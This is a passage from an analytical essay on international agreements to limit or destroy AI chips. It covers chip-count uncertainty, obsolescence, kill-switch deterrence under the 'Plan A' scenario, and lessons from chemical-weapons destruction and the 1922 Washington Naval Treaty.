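An error of 5 percent is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even after more tracing, on the order of a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for, and they use this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, as Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

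Greenblatt expects that intelligence agencies could probably count chips to within 5 percent, which would be enough for a basic version of the deal. A critic replied that public estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differed by 50 percent, and doubted that agencies would soon do better than independent researchers. China might also reasonably distrust sales records from American chipmakers, and the United States might distrust Chinese ones. Greenblatt answers that countries have had little reason to hide chips so far, so ordinary business records should exist for most of them. Governments could also use the negotiations to demonstrate what they have. Greenblatt seems to be right about a deal to destroy half of all chips, since a 5 percent error would leave only 10 percent more chips than planned, but a deal to destroy nearly all of them would need a much better count.

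Obsolescence can shrink the error from hidden chips, but only if the agreement lets the declared stock grow. After the 90 percent cut, the country has 10 declared chips and 5 hidden ones for every 100 it started with. If its declared stock then grows 2.5-fold a year, it has 25 declared chips after one year and about 62 after two. The hidden chips add 50 percent to the declared stock at first, 20 percent after one year and 8 percent after two. If the agreement also stops chip production, they continue to add 50 percent.

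The hidden chips do not become less capable in either case. If algorithms improve threefold a year, in two years the 5 hidden chips can do work that would take 45 today. Counting chips may also get harder as they age, because owners resell old chips and the original sales records do not show the later buyers. Negotiators who want an accurate count should therefore start early, even if they plan to destroy the chips later.

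### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would let countries keep building data centers while they slow AI development. According to Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, the countries would race toward superintelligence with far more hardware than they had before it.

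Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told the legal website Lawfare in August 2026 that 10 times the computing power might make AI research about three times as fast. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would make it about 10 times as fast. Davidson uses another figure from the AI Futures Project, a fivefold speedup for each tenfold increase in computing power, which gives a 25-fold speedup by 2033. With either figure, a race that might have taken a year could be over within weeks.

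Mutually Assured Compute Destruction is the plan's safeguard. The new data centers would have kill switches that either country could use. The United States would build its centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other's forces could easily reach them in case someone had sabotaged the switches. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy the cheater's new data centers and stop sending the messages.

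Koopmanschap and Barten find kill switches in four of the eight proposals they compare. Plan A's arrangement resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal in which states would deter any bid to dominate AI by threatening to sabotage it, but under Plan A the countries agree on the means of destruction in advance.

Davidson notes that countries would keep older chips in "cold storage", beyond the reach of the kill switches, with roughly as much computing power as they had before the deal. This is a hedge stockpile, and its relative value could recover. By 2033 the stored chips would be about 1 percent of the world's computing power, which makes them look worthless. If both countries then destroyed each other's new data centers, the stored chips would again provide most of the remaining computing power.

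By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the exposed computing power and China has 20 percent. The United States also has 80 percent of the computing power in cold storage, while China has only 8 percent. Carrying out the threat would therefore reduce China's computing power from about half of the American total to a tenth of it. This would give the Chinese government good reason to hesitate to carry it out, even if it caught the United States cheating.

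Davidson thinks that either country might hesitate to destroy a cheater's data centers, because the cheater would destroy that country's centers in return. Fear of retaliation is useful in nuclear deterrence because it discourages a first strike, but here it would discourage a country from responding to cheating. The economic damage would be certain and immediate, and the response might not even stop the cheater, who could already have copied its best models and methods to a safe place.

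Destroying the data centers might also not be enough. By the 2030s in the scenario, the cheater could rebuild quickly unless the victim also destroyed the cheater's chip factories and robots, which make up most of the physical economy by then. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but nobody could stop the destruction if the systems raised a false alarm.

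False alarms are a worry even when people decide whether to destroy the chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can show whether a country has launched missiles, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A government might also use the kill switches for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than the American economy did, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centers are economic hostages. A government that might lose its data centers at any moment is under pressure to act first, while one whose nuclear forces can survive an attack can wait.

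Kokotajlo defends the kill switch as a less violent option than missile strikes, which countries afraid of a rival's data centers might launch anyway and which could start a world war. He regards it as a last resort and says Plan A could work without it, at greater risk. There is a considerable chance it would be needed. A contributor to the scenario, commenting on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040 at about 50 percent. The same comment gave a secret project only about a 10 percent chance of success by then.

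Obsolescence weakens this form of deterrence, because a threat to destroy chips works only while the chips are valuable to their owner. In the four-option example, the owner stands to lose $4.3 billion of future income in the first year and $0.9 billion after three years. Plan A keeps the stakes high by continually adding new chips, but those chips are also the reason a collapse would be so dangerous.

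Davidson would rather the AI chips not be built. Governments that start by limiting hardware can allow more later if that seems safe, but those that build it first would have to destroy working data centers and factories to change course. Davidson expects people to be very reluctant to do that. If so, it is much easier to get agreement to limit chips before they are built than once they are earning money.

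### Chemical weapons and battleships

The United States destroyed its large stockpile of chemical weapons partly because of its age. It stopped making the weapons in 1969, and by the mid-1980s it still had more than 30,000 tons of nerve and mustard agents. Defense officials considered most of the stockpile obsolete. Much of it was in bulk containers instead of usable weapons, and some rockets had begun to leak. In November 1985 Congress ordered the Pentagon to destroy all of it by 1994.

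Age clearly made destruction easier to accept here, since the weapons were dangerous to keep and would have been little use in a war. But the same law set the terms for producing new binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals mix to form a nerve agent on the way to the target. Congress was replacing a reserve, which is easier than giving one up. A company that scraps its A100s because it has ordered newer chips is doing something similar, and its decision is little evidence of whether it would accept having no chips.

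The United States later gave up the binary weapons, but not because they were old. It had started making them only in 1987 and stopped in 1990, as it reached an agreement with the Soviet Union to cut both countries' stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, then required every member to destroy its chemical weapons, old or new, under international inspection. American leaders could accept this because other countries were bound by the same rules and the United States had other ways to deter a chemical attack.

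Destroying the old weapons took far longer than agreeing to do it. Residents near the storage sites objected to incinerators, and the Army had to develop other methods for some sites. Workers destroyed the last rocket in Kentucky in July 2023, 29 years after the original deadline. The cost had risen from an early estimate of under $2 billion to around $40 billion. Chips should be much easier to destroy, since shredding them carries no risk of releasing nerve gas. But if the work took even a tenth as long as it did for the weapons, most of the danger in the four-option example would have passed before it was finished.

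The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better guide to what a rival wants destroyed. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building larger battleships. At the opening of the Washington conference in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American ships and asked Britain and Japan to make similar cuts. Fifteen were older battleships, and the other 15 were still under construction, with more than $330 million already spent on them.

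The older ships were easy to offer for scrapping because most were of a type that the British battleship Dreadnought had made obsolete in 1906, much as new chips can make old ones obsolete. But scrapping only these would hardly have slowed the naval race, because the other navies feared the ships still to come. The United States finished two of its 15 new ships, turned two into aircraft carriers and gave up the other 11. One of these, the battleship Washington, was about three-quarters complete when the Navy sank it as a target in 1924.

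Several features of the treaty made this acceptable. Britain and Japan gave up new ships too, and the treaty set ratios for the fleets that remained. It limited each fleet by tonnage, so a country could not comply by scrapping many small ships. Members had six months to make most of the condemned ships unfit for combat and 18 months to finish scrapping them. The treaty also stopped nearly all construction of new battleships for ten years, so no country could quickly replace the ships it had scrapped. Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later.

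The treaty generally let a country replace a battleship only once it was 20 years old. This rule controlled how fast countries could renew their remaining fleets, but it was not why any of them gave up new ships.

A deal on AI chips that followed this model would destroy some of the newest chips early and limit the production of more. It would be harder to accept in one respect. Stopping work on a battleship saved a government the rest of the construction cost and decades of running costs, whereas a government that destroyed a new H100 would have to compensate an owner who expected to earn $15,000 from it in the next year.
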